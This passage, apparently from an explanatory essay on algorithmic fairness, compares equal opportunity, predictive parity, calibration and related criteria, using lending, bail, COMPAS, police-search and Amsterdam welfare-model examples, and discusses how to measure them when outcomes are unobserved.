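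The bank sees 50 applicants in group B with a score of 0.3. It expects 15 of them to repay, but it can't tell which. Whether those 15 have a claim that the other 35 lack depends on why they will repay. If they have something that the score misses, such as relatives who would help in a bad month, they already differ from the others, and a better-informed bank would have approved them. But if it's a matter of luck, such as whose employer happens to close, nothing sets them apart today, and equal opportunity gives them a claim because of something that hasn't happened yet.

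Baer and colleagues develop this objection with their own loan example. Race affects credit rating, and both credit rating and the loan's interest rate affect repayment, but the interest rate is unrelated to race. A score based only on the interest rate violates separation, even though it seems innocuous. Among applicants with poor credit ratings, those who repay tend to have had low interest rates. Repayers in the group with poorer ratings therefore have lower interest rates on average than other repayers, and so different scores. In a version with a continuous outcome, they can restore separation only by adjusting each score for the applicant's race and adding random noise to the scores of the group that is easier to predict.

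A defender of equal opportunity can reply that we can judge a policy by a standard even if nobody could follow it case by case. A court wrongs an innocent person by convicting them, even if the jury weighed the evidence properly, and we can ask whether such wrongs fall mostly on one group. According to Loi and Heitz, Hellman replies that equal predictive accuracy is mainly about what to believe, not what to do. Even if the bank is right to believe that an applicant has a 30% chance of repaying, it may still have to decide how to share out the harm from its mistakes. This answer is good if the 15 repayers really differ from the others, but it is weaker the more repayment depends on luck.

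### Equal scores and unequal error rates

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal error rates are not in themselves a sign of unfairness. The paper gives the example of a teacher who marks papers from two sections of a course. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, 2 of them mistaken, and 20 Bs in Section 2, 4 of them mistaken, so 80% of the Bs are correct in both sections. However, the teacher has marked down 10% of the papers that deserved an A in Section 1 and 40% of those in Section 2.

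Filbert, who wrote one of the four papers, complains that being in Section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong mark. Long thinks that Filbert can complain about the mistake, but not that the marking was unfair to his section. If the teacher applied one rubric to every paper, Filbert's would have got the same mark in Section 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* makes a similar distinction between non-comparative and comparative complaints.

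The argument depends on that last condition, because a biased teacher could produce the same figures. Suppose the papers in both sections were equally easy to judge, and that a fair teacher would give a B to 80% of the B papers and 10% of the A papers in each. Section 2 would then get 17 Bs, 16 of them correct. A teacher who marked down three more A papers there would get exactly Long's numbers, and Filbert would be right. So neither the 80% accuracy in both sections nor the difference between 10% and 40% shows whether the marking was fair. To find out, we would have to know how the teacher decided on the marks.

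Long holds that a fair procedure uses its threshold to give proper weight to the interests of everyone exposed to its mistakes. If mistakes are equally bad for everyone, everyone should face the same threshold, and the scores should be calibrated. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants, and a judge, unaware of this, detains everyone at 8 or above. A Black defendant with a score of 8 then has a 40% chance of being detained by mistake, compared with 20% for a white defendant. The judge is in effect applying a lower risk threshold to Black defendants.

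Equalising error rates, by contrast, shifts the thresholds according to base rates, regardless of people's interests. Long imagines a programme that uses COMPAS scores to choose high-risk people for a cash payment. Equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, making the money harder for them to get. Corbett-Davies and Goel take a related position. In a talk announced as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel warned that equalising error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect, and said it is often better to treat similarly risky people similarly.

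One reply is that mistakes are often worse for some people than for others. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) suppose that past injustice has made women more likely than men to default. A lender that equalised error rates would have to be more lenient towards women, which amounts to treating a mistaken refusal as worse for them. Weerts and colleagues think this could be justified, because people whom injustice has already harmed have reason to reject a system that reproduces it. Long accepts that differences in how bad mistakes are can justify different thresholds, and suggests that detention before trial may well be worse for Black defendants and their communities.

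However, thresholds that reflect such harms needn't produce equal TPRs. Suppose again that a mistaken refusal lowers a repayer's utility by 4 in group B and by nothing in group A. If the bank considered only the applicants' interests, a loan would be worth giving at a score of 0.3 in B but not in A. The bank would approve everybody in B, so B's TPR would be 1, while A's would stay at 0.913. So a person who favours leniency because refusals hurt B more should set the thresholds by the size of that harm. A person who insists on equal TPRs has to believe that equal chances for repayers matter in themselves.

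### A decision that means the same for everyone

Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that a risk rating should be equally reliable for every group. In lending, this would make approval equally good evidence that a person will repay, whether they come from A or B. On Leben's reading, Northpointe's position is about intention. The designers set out to classify people, so they are responsible for whether the classifications are equally accurate, while any inequality in error rates is a side effect they foresaw but didn't intend.

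Hedden gives the best-known philosophical argument on this side, but it supports calibrated scores more than predictive parity. In his example, each person receives a random coin labelled with its true probability of landing heads, and is then sent at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Hedden regards this algorithm as perfectly fair, and no other could predict better. Suppose the coins land heads in exact proportion to their labels.

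| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate | 10/20 = 0.5 | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| TPR | 9/10 = 0.9 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| FPR | 3/10 = 0.3 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| PPV | 9/12 = 0.75 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

The rooms have equal base rates but differ in TPR, FPR and PPV. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, this algorithm satisfies only calibration. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten, including equal PPV and equal TPR, is necessary for fairness.

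The case for calibration is that a score should have the same evidential value whoever receives it. Hedden describes equal PPV as an extension of that idea from scores to yes-or-no predictions, but the coin example shows where the extension fails. A prediction of heads covers coins labelled 0.75 in one room and 0.6 in the other, so it discards information in the labels. This matters if other people see only the prediction. Someone who learned that "heads" was right 75% of the time in Room A, and assumed the same of Room B, would be too confident about the people there. This argument therefore supports predictive parity only where people have to rely on the decision and can't see the score, and even then it might be simpler to show them the score.

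### Replies to Hedden

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept Hedden's conclusion about the coins but deny that it applies to lending or bail. We can learn a coin's probability by tossing it a thousand times, but we can't release a defendant that often, so a risk tool has to draw on what other defendants did. They compare pricing a driver's insurance from the driver's own record with pricing it from the accidents of people of the same age and gender. They argue that the second method fails to treat the driver as an individual, and that this is wrong unless something outweighs it. The benefits of good predictions may outweigh it, but perhaps only if the harm of misclassification is shared proportionately between groups. Equalised odds could ensure that it is. They don't claim to know which criterion does this, but they argue that Hedden's example gives no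 reason to rule any of them out.

Against this, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued that judging people on individual evidence also relies on generalisations. Viganò and colleagues agree that both methods are statistical, but say that generalising from someone's past conduct doesn't mean treating that person as an example of a type. They also consider the objection that if predicting from other people's data is already unfair, a further fairness criterion is redundant. They reply that the practice needs justifying, and the criterion may determine whether it is justified.

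Their distinction doesn't apply to a variation in Hedden's own article, which assigns people to two rooms at random. Their scores can come from any calibrated algorithm that predicts default or reoffending, however it was trained. TPR and PPV may differ between the rooms, though the algorithm treats nobody worse because of their room. The rooms, however, don't matter outside the example. Hedden grants that race and gender, unlike rooms, influence the features people have, and that a violated criterion may be some evidence of unfairness. An unequal TPR or PPV is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself establish that anyone was treated unfairly.

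Other critics reject calibration, the criterion that Hedden does not rule out. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration is enough to show unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

### Is it circular to compare people by the decision?

Suppose a judge detains two defendants from different groups, and we want to know whether the judge treated them fairly. If we say they have equal claims because both were detained, we seem to take for granted the decision we are examining. Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, make this assumption explicit when they say that sufficiency is appropriate if everyone who gets the same decision equally deserves the benefit at stake.

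A defender of predictive parity can avoid this circularity by arguing that the decision creates the claim. When a bank approves a loan, it leads the borrower to believe they can afford it. Borrowers in both groups rely on the bank's judgement to the same extent, so that judgement should be equally reliable for both. This argument doesn't assume that the bank was right to approve them. It works less well for detention, since a detained defendant hasn't chosen to rely on anything.

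The defence also doesn't cover the people the bank refuses. Predictive parity holds even if the bank approves only one applicant in B, as long as that person is as likely to repay as A's borrowers. An applicant in B who would repay then has a 1.5% chance of getting a loan, compared with 91% in A.

One remedy is to require equal FOR as well. Of the 99 people refused in B, about 51% would have repaid, compared with 30% of those refused in A, so the scheme fails sufficiency. Someone who uses predictive parity alone has to rely on a separate rule, or on the bank's wish for profit, to keep the number of approvals up. (Equal opportunity has the opposite blind spot, as the lottery for 91% of B's applicants showed.)

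### Two theories of equal opportunity

In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, Heidari, Loi and colleagues connect the two ways of comparing people to two philosophical accounts of equal opportunity. Economists who model equal opportunity divide the causes of how well someone does into circumstances, which the person isn't accountable for, and effort, which includes everything that can justify inequality. Opportunity is equal if people who make the same effort have the same prospects whatever their circumstances.

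The accounts differ in how they measure effort. On the Rawlsian account, named after John Rawls, effort is an absolute quantity that doesn't depend on a person's group or on the policy in force. On the luck-egalitarian account, which Heidari and colleagues take from John Roemer, effort is a person's rank within their own group. Suppose effort is years of education. Two women, Alice and Anna, have 5 and 3 years, and two men, Bob and Ben, have 5 and 7. The Rawlsian account gives Alice and Bob the same job prospects because they have the same number of years. The luck-egalitarian account gives Alice the same prospects as Ben because each has the most education in their gender group.

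Heidari and colleagues then show which assumptions turn each account into a statistical criterion.

| | Separation | Predictive value parity (equal PPV and equal FOR) |
|---|---|---|
| What people are accountable for | Their true outcome | The prediction made about them |
| What they actually receive | The predicted label, or decision | Their true outcome |
| Account of equal opportunity | Rawlsian | Luck-egalitarian |

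Separation requires us to assume that everyone with the same true outcome is equally accountable for it. In lending, this would mean that a borrower who defaulted because a factory closed deserved a loan no more than one who never meant to repay. Heidari and colleagues warn that true outcomes may instead reflect past injustice.

Predictive value parity requires two assumptions. The first is that the prediction reflects what a person is accountable for. In a similar way, drink-driving law punishes equally drunk drivers alike, although few of them crash, because we think luck separates those who crash from those who don't. The second is that people's welfare depends on their true outcome, not on the prediction itself. Heidari and colleagues describe a course with a hard oral exam, where a student who fails must wait a year to retake it. A tool predicts from students' study habits whether they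 would pass, and students use the prediction to decide when to sit the exam. Students benefit from passing, and they are responsible for how they studied. Those who are told they will pass should therefore be equally likely to pass, whatever their race.

The step from rank to decision is less convincing in lending. There are only two possible decisions, so Heidari and colleagues treat them as two ranks, and everyone approved has the same rank. But the bank approves the top 80% of group A and the top 50% of group B. Roemer used ranks to correct for differences between groups, and ranks defined by the bank's decision no longer do that.

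On this analysis the impossibility results are less troubling, because the conflicting criteria rest on different assumptions about what people are accountable for. Usually at most one of those assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so there is often no moral reason to want both criteria. For those who still want to satisfy both in part, *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) defines spanning, a condition weaker than calibration that can hold together with equalised odds outside trivial cases.

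### When a score has to mean the same thing

Loi and Heitz reach a similar conclusion from a theory of discrimination. They adopt the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, on which treating someone worse because they belong to a socially salient group is discrimination only if further conditions hold. The relevant condition is usually that many acts of the same type would leave the group worse off than others. They then construct two cases.

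In one example, Ann and Bob use a film recommendation service. Each recommendation comes with a score, which they take to be the chance that they will like the film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0, so each watches a film whenever its score is above 0.5. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Bob therefore watches some films he will probably dislike and skips others he would probably enjoy, and he does worse than Ann on average. If the service treats all men and women this way, it discriminates against men.

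Equal error rates wouldn't prevent this. Loi and Heitz suppose that men and women are wrongly steered towards films equally often, but that the true probability of liking those films is about 0.1 for the men and 0.4 for the women. Each mistake then lowers a man's utility by 0.8 on average and a woman's by 0.2.

In the other case, a judge decides on parole. A prisoner who wouldn't reoffend suffers a harm of 1 if the judge keeps them in prison, and nobody else suffers any harm that counts. The judge uses different thresholds for men and women so that the error rates are the same for both. Since the base rates differ, "high risk" and "low risk" can't both mean the same thing for men as for women. But men and women who wouldn't reoffend have the same chance of being kept in prison, so neither group is worse off, and the judge doesn't discriminate.

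The result in the parole case depends on comparing men and women who wouldn't reoffend, so it already uses the true outcome as the claim differentiator. Loi and Heitz acknowledge this in a note and also work out the alternative of averaging the harm over all prisoners of each sex. The error rates then have to differ, in inverse proportion to the share of each group that wouldn't reoffend. They prove that even this kind of equality doesn't require the ratings to mean the same thing for both sexes. The example therefore shows that predictive value parity isn't always necessary, but it can't persuade someone who thinks the decision is the right basis for comparison.

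The cases differ in who acts on the score. Ann and Bob use it to make their own choices, so they suffer directly if it misleads them. The prisoners make no choices based on their ratings, and what matters to them is whether the judge releases them.

### Questions for choosing a criterion

Baumann and Heitz give a procedure for making this choice. The analyst defines the benefit or harm at stake, the groups, and the feature that justifies unequal treatment. Baumann and Heitz call this feature the justifier, and it corresponds to the claim differentiator. The analyst then decides which values of the justifier matter for fairness. If the justifier is the true outcome Y, the result is separation when both values matter and equal opportunity when only Y=1 matters. If the justifier is the decision D, the result is sufficiency when both values matter and predictive parity when only D=1 matters.

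Their mapping treats the benefit as either the decision alone or the outcome alone. With the utility weights, the benefit can be any combination of the two, as long as the weights that the criterion depends on differ from each other and are the same for both groups. The table gives one defensible set of answers for three settings.

| Question | Lending | Bail | Medical screening |
|---|---|---|---|
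| What does the decision do to the person? | A loan helps people who repay and hurts people who default | Detention takes away liberty | Treatment helps people with the disease and gives the others only side effects |
| Which groups should do equally well? | Those covered by discrimination law | Black and white defendants | Ethnic groups, or women and men |
| What gives people an equal claim? | Being able to repay | Not being a danger | Having the disease |
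| Whose treatment matters for fairness? | Repayers, and defaulters too if a bad loan does serious harm | People who would not reoffend | People with the disease, and healthy people too if the side effects are severe |
| Which criterion follows? | Equal TPR, or separation | Equal FPR | Equal TPR, or separation |

The first question may have no clear answer. Narayanan (2025) thinks in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties usually have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". For example, if judges often ignore a risk rating, equalizing its rates across groups may have little effect on who is detained, so the analyst should measure the judges' decisions instead.

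In lending, Baumann and Heitz derive equal opportunity by assuming that only repayers deserve a loan and that mistaken approvals don't matter for fairness. They add that this would be wrong if a loan harms people who can't repay it. It does in the running example, where a default is worth −5 to the borrower, so an analyst who thinks fairness covers this harm should choose separation. Predictive parity follows only from a different answer to the third question, such as that the bank has an equal obligation to everyone it has encouraged to borrow.

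For bail, Baumann and Heitz argue that the main fairness issue is detaining people who wouldn't have reoffended. This calls for equal FPRs, so that people who wouldn't reoffend have the same chance of release in every group, which is equal opportunity with the labels reversed. They tested this on ProPublica's data with their own model. A threshold of 0.5 for everyone gave FPRs of 35% for Black defendants and 21% for white defendants, and 66.8% of decisions were correct. Thresholds of 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.44 for white defendants brought both FPRs to 30%, with 66.2% of decisions correct. Leben describes a rule of thumb from Aequitas, a toolkit for auditing bias, that agrees with these choices. The rule is to compare FPRs when decisions punish people and false negative rates when decisions assist them. Leben objects that it permits any amount of inequality in mistakes that benefit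 people, such as releasing dangerous defendants.

In medical screening, whose utilities should be equal may depend on who acts on the result. If a hospital decides which patients to treat, TPR should be equal across groups, because patients who have the disease need treatment equally, whatever their group. Weerts and colleagues explain that if poor nutrition has made a disease more common in one group, equal selection rates would deprive some of its members of treatment they need.

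If patients receive the result and decide for themselves, they are in Ann and Bob's position. Suppose a positive result means a 60% chance of disease for women and 30% for men, and treatment is worthwhile only above 50%. Men who rely on the 60% figure will accept treatment that does them more harm than good on average. Predictive parity would prevent this. Telling each patient the figure for their sex would also prevent it, and would let the hospital keep TPR equal.

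## Measuring each criterion when some outcomes are never seen

A bank learns which of its borrowers repay, but never which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the bank's decisions determine which outcomes it sees. This makes equal opportunity harder to check than predictive parity, since TPR depends on everyone who would repay, including those the bank refused, while PPV depends only on approved applicants.

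### What the bank can count

So far, the refused row of the lending table has come from calibrated scores. If the bank uses only the outcomes it has seen, the table has gaps.

| | Would repay (Y=1) | Would default (Y=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (D=1) | 63 in A, 36 in B | 17 in A, 14 in B | 80 in A, 50 in B |
| Refused (D=0) | Unseen: 0 to 20 in A, 0 to 50 in B | Unseen: 0 to 20 in A, 0 to 50 in B | 20 in A, 50 in B |
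| Total | Unseen: 63 to 83 in A, 36 to 86 in B | Unseen: 17 to 37 in A, 14 to 64 in B | 100 in each |

The bank can calculate both PPVs exactly, as 63/80 and 36/50. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, count this as a practical advantage of criteria that compare people given the same decision. But only equal PPV has this advantage. The bank can't check full sufficiency, because that also requires equal FOR, which depends on the unseen outcomes of refused applicants.

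If all 50 refused applicants in B would have defaulted, the bank approved every repayer in B, and B's TPR is 36/36 = 1. If all 50 would have repaid, it is 36/86 = 0.419. A's TPR is between 0.759 and 1. The gap in TPR could therefore be anything from 0.581 in A's favour to 0.241 in B's favour, so the bank can't tell which group's repayers are approved at a lower rate.

To calculate each group's TPR, the bank only needs an estimate of that group's base rate. TPR × base rate equals PPV × selection rate, which the bank knows is 0.36 in B. B's TPR is therefore 0.36 divided by B's base rate.

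The borrowers' records alone are not enough to measure TPR, because everyone in them got a loan, and TPR calculated from them would be 1 in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal-opportunity gap calculated this way is always zero, however unequal the decisions are.

In bail cases, where D=1 is detention and Y=1 is a new crime if released, we see outcomes only for people with D=0, so we can compute FOR but not PPV. Predictive parity is easier to measure than equal opportunity only when D=1 reveals the outcome, as in lending, hiring and police searches.

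### Estimating the missing outcomes

The simplest remedy is to fill in the refused applicants' outcomes from their scores, which is where the TPRs of 0.913 and 0.706 came from. This requires the outcomes to be missing at random, meaning that among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, those the bank refused are as likely to repay as those it approved. The assumption fails if a loan officer turned people down because of something not recorded in the file.

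*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. A strict threshold violates this. If a score of 0.3 is below the threshold, nobody with that score gets a loan, so the bank cannot use outcomes to check whether 30% of them would repay.

Suppose the true figure is 20% in both groups. A's TPR is then 63/67 = 0.940 and B's is 36/46 = 0.783, so the gap is 0.158 instead of 0.207. Valdrighi and colleagues give a general formula for the distortion:

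measured TPR = true TPR × (1 − refusal rate × overestimate / estimated base rate)

If the scores overestimate refused applicants' chance of repaying by 0.1 on average, the measured TPR falls by about 3% in A and 10% in B, mainly because the bank refuses more people in B. An algorithm trained to close the measured gap can therefore do so by exploiting errors in the estimates, without narrowing the true gap. To guarantee that the true gap is within a given tolerance, Valdrighi and colleagues require the measured gap to be less than half that tolerance and also limit the estimation error.

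A bank that doesn't trust its scores can lend to some low scorers at random. If it randomly approves 10 of B's 50 applicants scored 0.3, each represents five applicants, so three repayments would imply 15 repayers among the 50. This method, called inverse probability weighting, counts each observed person as one divided by their chance of being observed. Random selection makes the assumption true by design, but the sample is small. Three repayments out of ten are compatible with a true repayment rate from about 7% to 65%, which puts B's TPR between about 0.5 and 0.9. With ten times as many applicants and 100 trial loans, 30 repayments would narrow the TPR range to about 0.64 to 0.77.

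The bank loses 0.4 on average on each of these loans, and the borrower, whose outcome makes the measurement possible, can expect to lose 0.5. A bank can spread its losses over several rounds of lending by pooling outcomes from all its past rules, as Valdrighi and colleagues do. In partly synthetic environments, their algorithm came close to the fairness and performance of one that had every outcome.

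An analyst who accepts none of these assumptions can still report a range of possible values. Liu and colleagues show that this is sometimes enough to construct a rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Here accuracy means the share of correct decisions, and fairness means equal selection rates, which can be measured without outcomes. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but Liu and colleagues warn that a developer who measures accuracy only where outcomes are visible may overstate it where it matters most.

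### Judges who differ in leniency

Existing differences in leniency among decision makers can sometimes take the place of an experiment. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses such differences to compare release rates for white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. A defendant has misconduct potential if, once released, they would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended. The study covers 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

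The courts assign judges by a rotating calendar, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random within a given court and period. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants of each race would estimate the average risk for that race, which is the missing base rate. No judge was that lenient, so for each race Arnold and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate, then extended the fitted curve to a release rate of 100%. In their main version, the estimated average risk was 0.346 for white defendants and 0.436 for Black defendants.

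The citywide averages allow a rough version of the next step, without the study's adjustments for court and time.

| Share of defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 0.563 | 0.464 |
| Released, misconduct | 0.204 | 0.231 |
| Detained | 0.233 | 0.305 |
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimate) | 0.346 | 0.436 |
| Release rate among those who would not | 0.563/0.654 = 0.861 | 0.464/0.564 = 0.823 |
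| Release rate among those who would | 0.204/0.346 = 0.590 | 0.231/0.436 = 0.530 |

With detention as D=1, the FPR is about 14% for white defendants and 18% for Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues average the gaps in the last two rows, weighting them by the overall shares of defendants without and with misconduct potential. Their measure is therefore closer to separation than to equal opportunity alone. After adjusting for court and time, they found that the release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants, and that 4.2 points of this gap remained when they compared defendants with the same misconduct potential. Two other ways of extending the curve both gave 5.4 points. By the most conservative estimate, 87% of judges released white defendants at a higher rate than Black defendants with the same potential.

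The extrapolation is the weak point, so Arnold and colleagues also calculated what they could conclude without it. From the observed outcomes alone, average risk could be anywhere from 0.204 to 0.437 for white defendants and from 0.231 to 0.536 for Black defendants. If white defendants' risk is 0.346, Black defendants' risk would have to be 0.516 for the disparity to vanish, which is almost twice the estimated difference. Using judges who release 90% of defendants, they could bound the disparity between 4 and 7 points. They also have to assume that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people, which they consider reasonable but untestable.

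A bank that applies one scoring rule everywhere has no lenient officers to learn from, although it may have records from when people made the decisions. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull extend their approach to algorithmic bail recommendations. They show that it is enough to estimate four numbers, two for each racial group: the group's average qualification and how closely the algorithm's recommendations track qualification within the group.

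### Outcome tests and infra-marginality

An older method, the outcome test, avoids the need for unseen outcomes by comparing people who received the same decision. The economist Gary Becker proposed it for lending. He reasoned that if minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, lenders must be approving only exceptionally qualified minority applicants. According to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), the outcome test has become one of the most popular ways to look for discrimination, especially in criminal justice.

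The test compares PPVs, and in the lending example it gives the wrong answer. The bank uses the same threshold for both groups, but PPV is higher in A, so an investigator would conclude that the bank holds A to a stricter standard. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) explains that a group's repayment rate averages over people with different levels of risk. A double standard would show in how the bank treats applicants near the cut-off, but the average also includes everyone far above it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

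*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example with police searches. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone with a chance of at least 10%, whatever their race. Searches then find contraband on 75% of the white drivers searched and 50% of the Black drivers searched, which makes it look as if officers set a lower bar for searching Black drivers.

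PPVs can also be equal when the bank treats equally qualified applicants differently by group. Suppose the bank still approves everyone above 0.5 in A, but in B it approves all 20 applicants at 0.9 and only 12 of the 30 at 0.6. It expects 25.2 repayments from these 32 loans, so PPV is 0.7875 in both groups. An applicant scored 0.6 is certain to get a loan in A but has a 40% chance in B, and the outcome test does not detect this difference.

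Simoiu and colleagues try to estimate the thresholds officers apply. Their threshold test uses search rates and success rates from many police departments to estimate both these thresholds and how risk is distributed within each race. They ran it on 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local departments.

| Drivers | Search rate | Searches that found contraband | Inferred threshold |
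|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The success rates for white and Black drivers are close, but the inferred threshold for white drivers is about twice that for Black drivers. In Raleigh, the two tests give opposite results. Searches of Black drivers succeeded more often (16% against 13% for white drivers), which on the outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. But the inferred threshold was lower for Black drivers (6% against 9%), which suggests bias against Black drivers.

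The estimates of these thresholds depend on a model. Simoiu and colleagues assume that the distribution of risk follows a particular family of curves, and that differences between races and between departments combine in a simple way. Without such assumptions, the same data can support opposite conclusions. Simoiu and colleagues show this by constructing two cases that have identical search and success rates but differ in which group faces the lower threshold. They give reasons to prefer their own test for Raleigh, but say it is hard to be sure.

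An investigator who knew the true thresholds would still be answering a different question from Arnold and colleagues. The bank's thresholds are equal, so there is no double standard at the margin, but repayers in B are much less likely than repayers in A to get a loan. Arnold and colleagues point out that outcome tests can't detect accurate statistical discrimination, where a decision maker acts on correct risk estimates and the groups differ in average risk or in how informative the evidence about them is. Whether such discrimination is unfair depends on which people have equal claims, and better data can't settle that.

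### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All these methods assume the recorded outcomes are accurate. Criminal justice records usually show arrests, not crimes, and police may be more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct.

Suppose that in ProPublica's COMPAS data, 10% of the new arrests of Black defendants in each rating category involved people who had committed no new crime, and that the records for white defendants are correct. The true PPV for Black defendants would then be 57% instead of 63%, below the 59% for white defendants. Their TPR would still be 72%, because its numerator and denominator both shrink by a tenth. Their FPR would rise from 45% to 47%, because the wrongly arrested would now count as people who didn't reoffend, and COMPAS had rated 72% of them higher risk. The biased labels would therefore make the ratings look more reliable for Black defendants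 than they are, and hide part of the gap in FPR between the two groups.

TPR is unaffected only because the error is equally common in both rating categories. If police watched people with high ratings more closely, the extra arrests would be concentrated among them, and the recorded TPR would also be too high.

In lending, the usual concern is the opposite. If staff are quicker to record a late payment as a default when the borrower is from B, B's measured PPV will be too low. If the bank responded by raising its standard for B, it would refuse good applicants because of how its staff recorded defaults.

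Lending at random or studying lenient judges doesn't solve this problem, because the extra outcomes it reveals come from the same faulty records. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure has this limitation. Heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may have raised Black defendants' measured misconduct potential, and a disparity of zero would show only that bail decisions added no further disparity.

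### When the decision changes the outcome

A detained defendant can't miss a court date or commit a crime on the street. Suppose 40 of 100 defendants would commit a new crime if released, and a judge detains 50 people, including 30 of those 40. The records will show 10 new crimes, all by people the judge released. If we count every detained defendant as someone who would not have committed a new crime, we get a TPR of 0 instead of 0.75, a PPV of 0 instead of 0.6, and an FPR of 0.56 instead of 0.33. Only the FOR of 0.2 is correct, because it is calculated from released defendants alone.

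The remedy is to define Y by what would happen under one fixed decision. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) sets Y=1 for defendants who would commit a violent crime if released, whether or not the judge releases them. Counterfactual equal opportunity then requires that such people be detained at the same rate in each group, and counterfactual predictive parity requires that they make up the same share of those detained in each group. (The paper itself uses equal FPR, which it calls predictive equality.) These definitions correct the meaning of the rates but leave the same cells unseen, so an analyst still needs one of the earlier remedies.

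Decisions can also cause the outcome being predicted. Suppose two groups each contain 100 offenders, of whom 60 will never reoffend, 20 will reoffend whatever happens, and 20 will reoffend only if a judge sends them to prison. In group A, the judge imprisons only the 20 who would reoffend anyway. In group B, the judge also imprisons the 20 who will reoffend only if imprisoned.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
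| Recorded TPR, FPR and PPV | 1, 0 and 1 | 1, 0 and 1 |
| TPR, FPR and PPV if Y means reoffending without prison | 1, 0 and 1 | 1, 0.25 and 0.5 |

Prediction looks perfect for both groups in the records, so the records satisfy equal opportunity, separation and sufficiency. But half of the people imprisoned in group B would not have offended if released.

The broader definition in Blandin and Kash's *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) needs no single reference decision. A person is qualified if some decision would turn out well for both sides, meaning that the person's utility would be at least τ and the decision maker's cost at most ρ. Qualified people in each group must then have the same chance of a utility of at least τ. In the example, 80 people in each group are qualified because, if the judge released them, they would be free and wouldn't reoffend. All 80 in A get that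 result, but only 60 in B do. To apply this definition, an analyst has to know how people would respond to decisions nobody made, which requires either an experiment or a good causal model.

### Amsterdam's welfare model, before and after launch

A criterion that holds on past data may fail in live use. Amsterdam found this with Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and published its analysis in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city wanted to share out the burden of needless investigations, so it aimed to wrongly flag the same proportion of all applicants in each group. This criterion differs from both equal opportunity and predictive parity.

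This false positive share equals the selection rate multiplied by (1 − PPV). It can therefore be calculated from flagged applicants alone, whereas TPR and FPR also require knowing which unflagged applications had something wrong with them. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the city's original model. (The TPRs follow from the other rates.)

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
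|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (flagged) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| FPR | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| PPV | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| TPR | 44% | 59% |

Among applicants with nothing wrong in their applications, non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. But flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often right, so someone comparing PPVs would have concluded that the model treated Dutch applicants more harshly.

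According to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The labels recorded what city staff had thought worth investigating, which the city admitted was open to interpretation. To correct the bias, the city's data scientists gave less weight to non-Western applicants with real errors in their applications and more weight to Western applicants with such errors. On past applications, this almost equalised the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in PPV widened, as did the gap in FPR between full-time parents and everyone else.

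In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on incoming applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, whereas the original model had been biased against men. The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but they mostly increased, and the city shelved the project that November.

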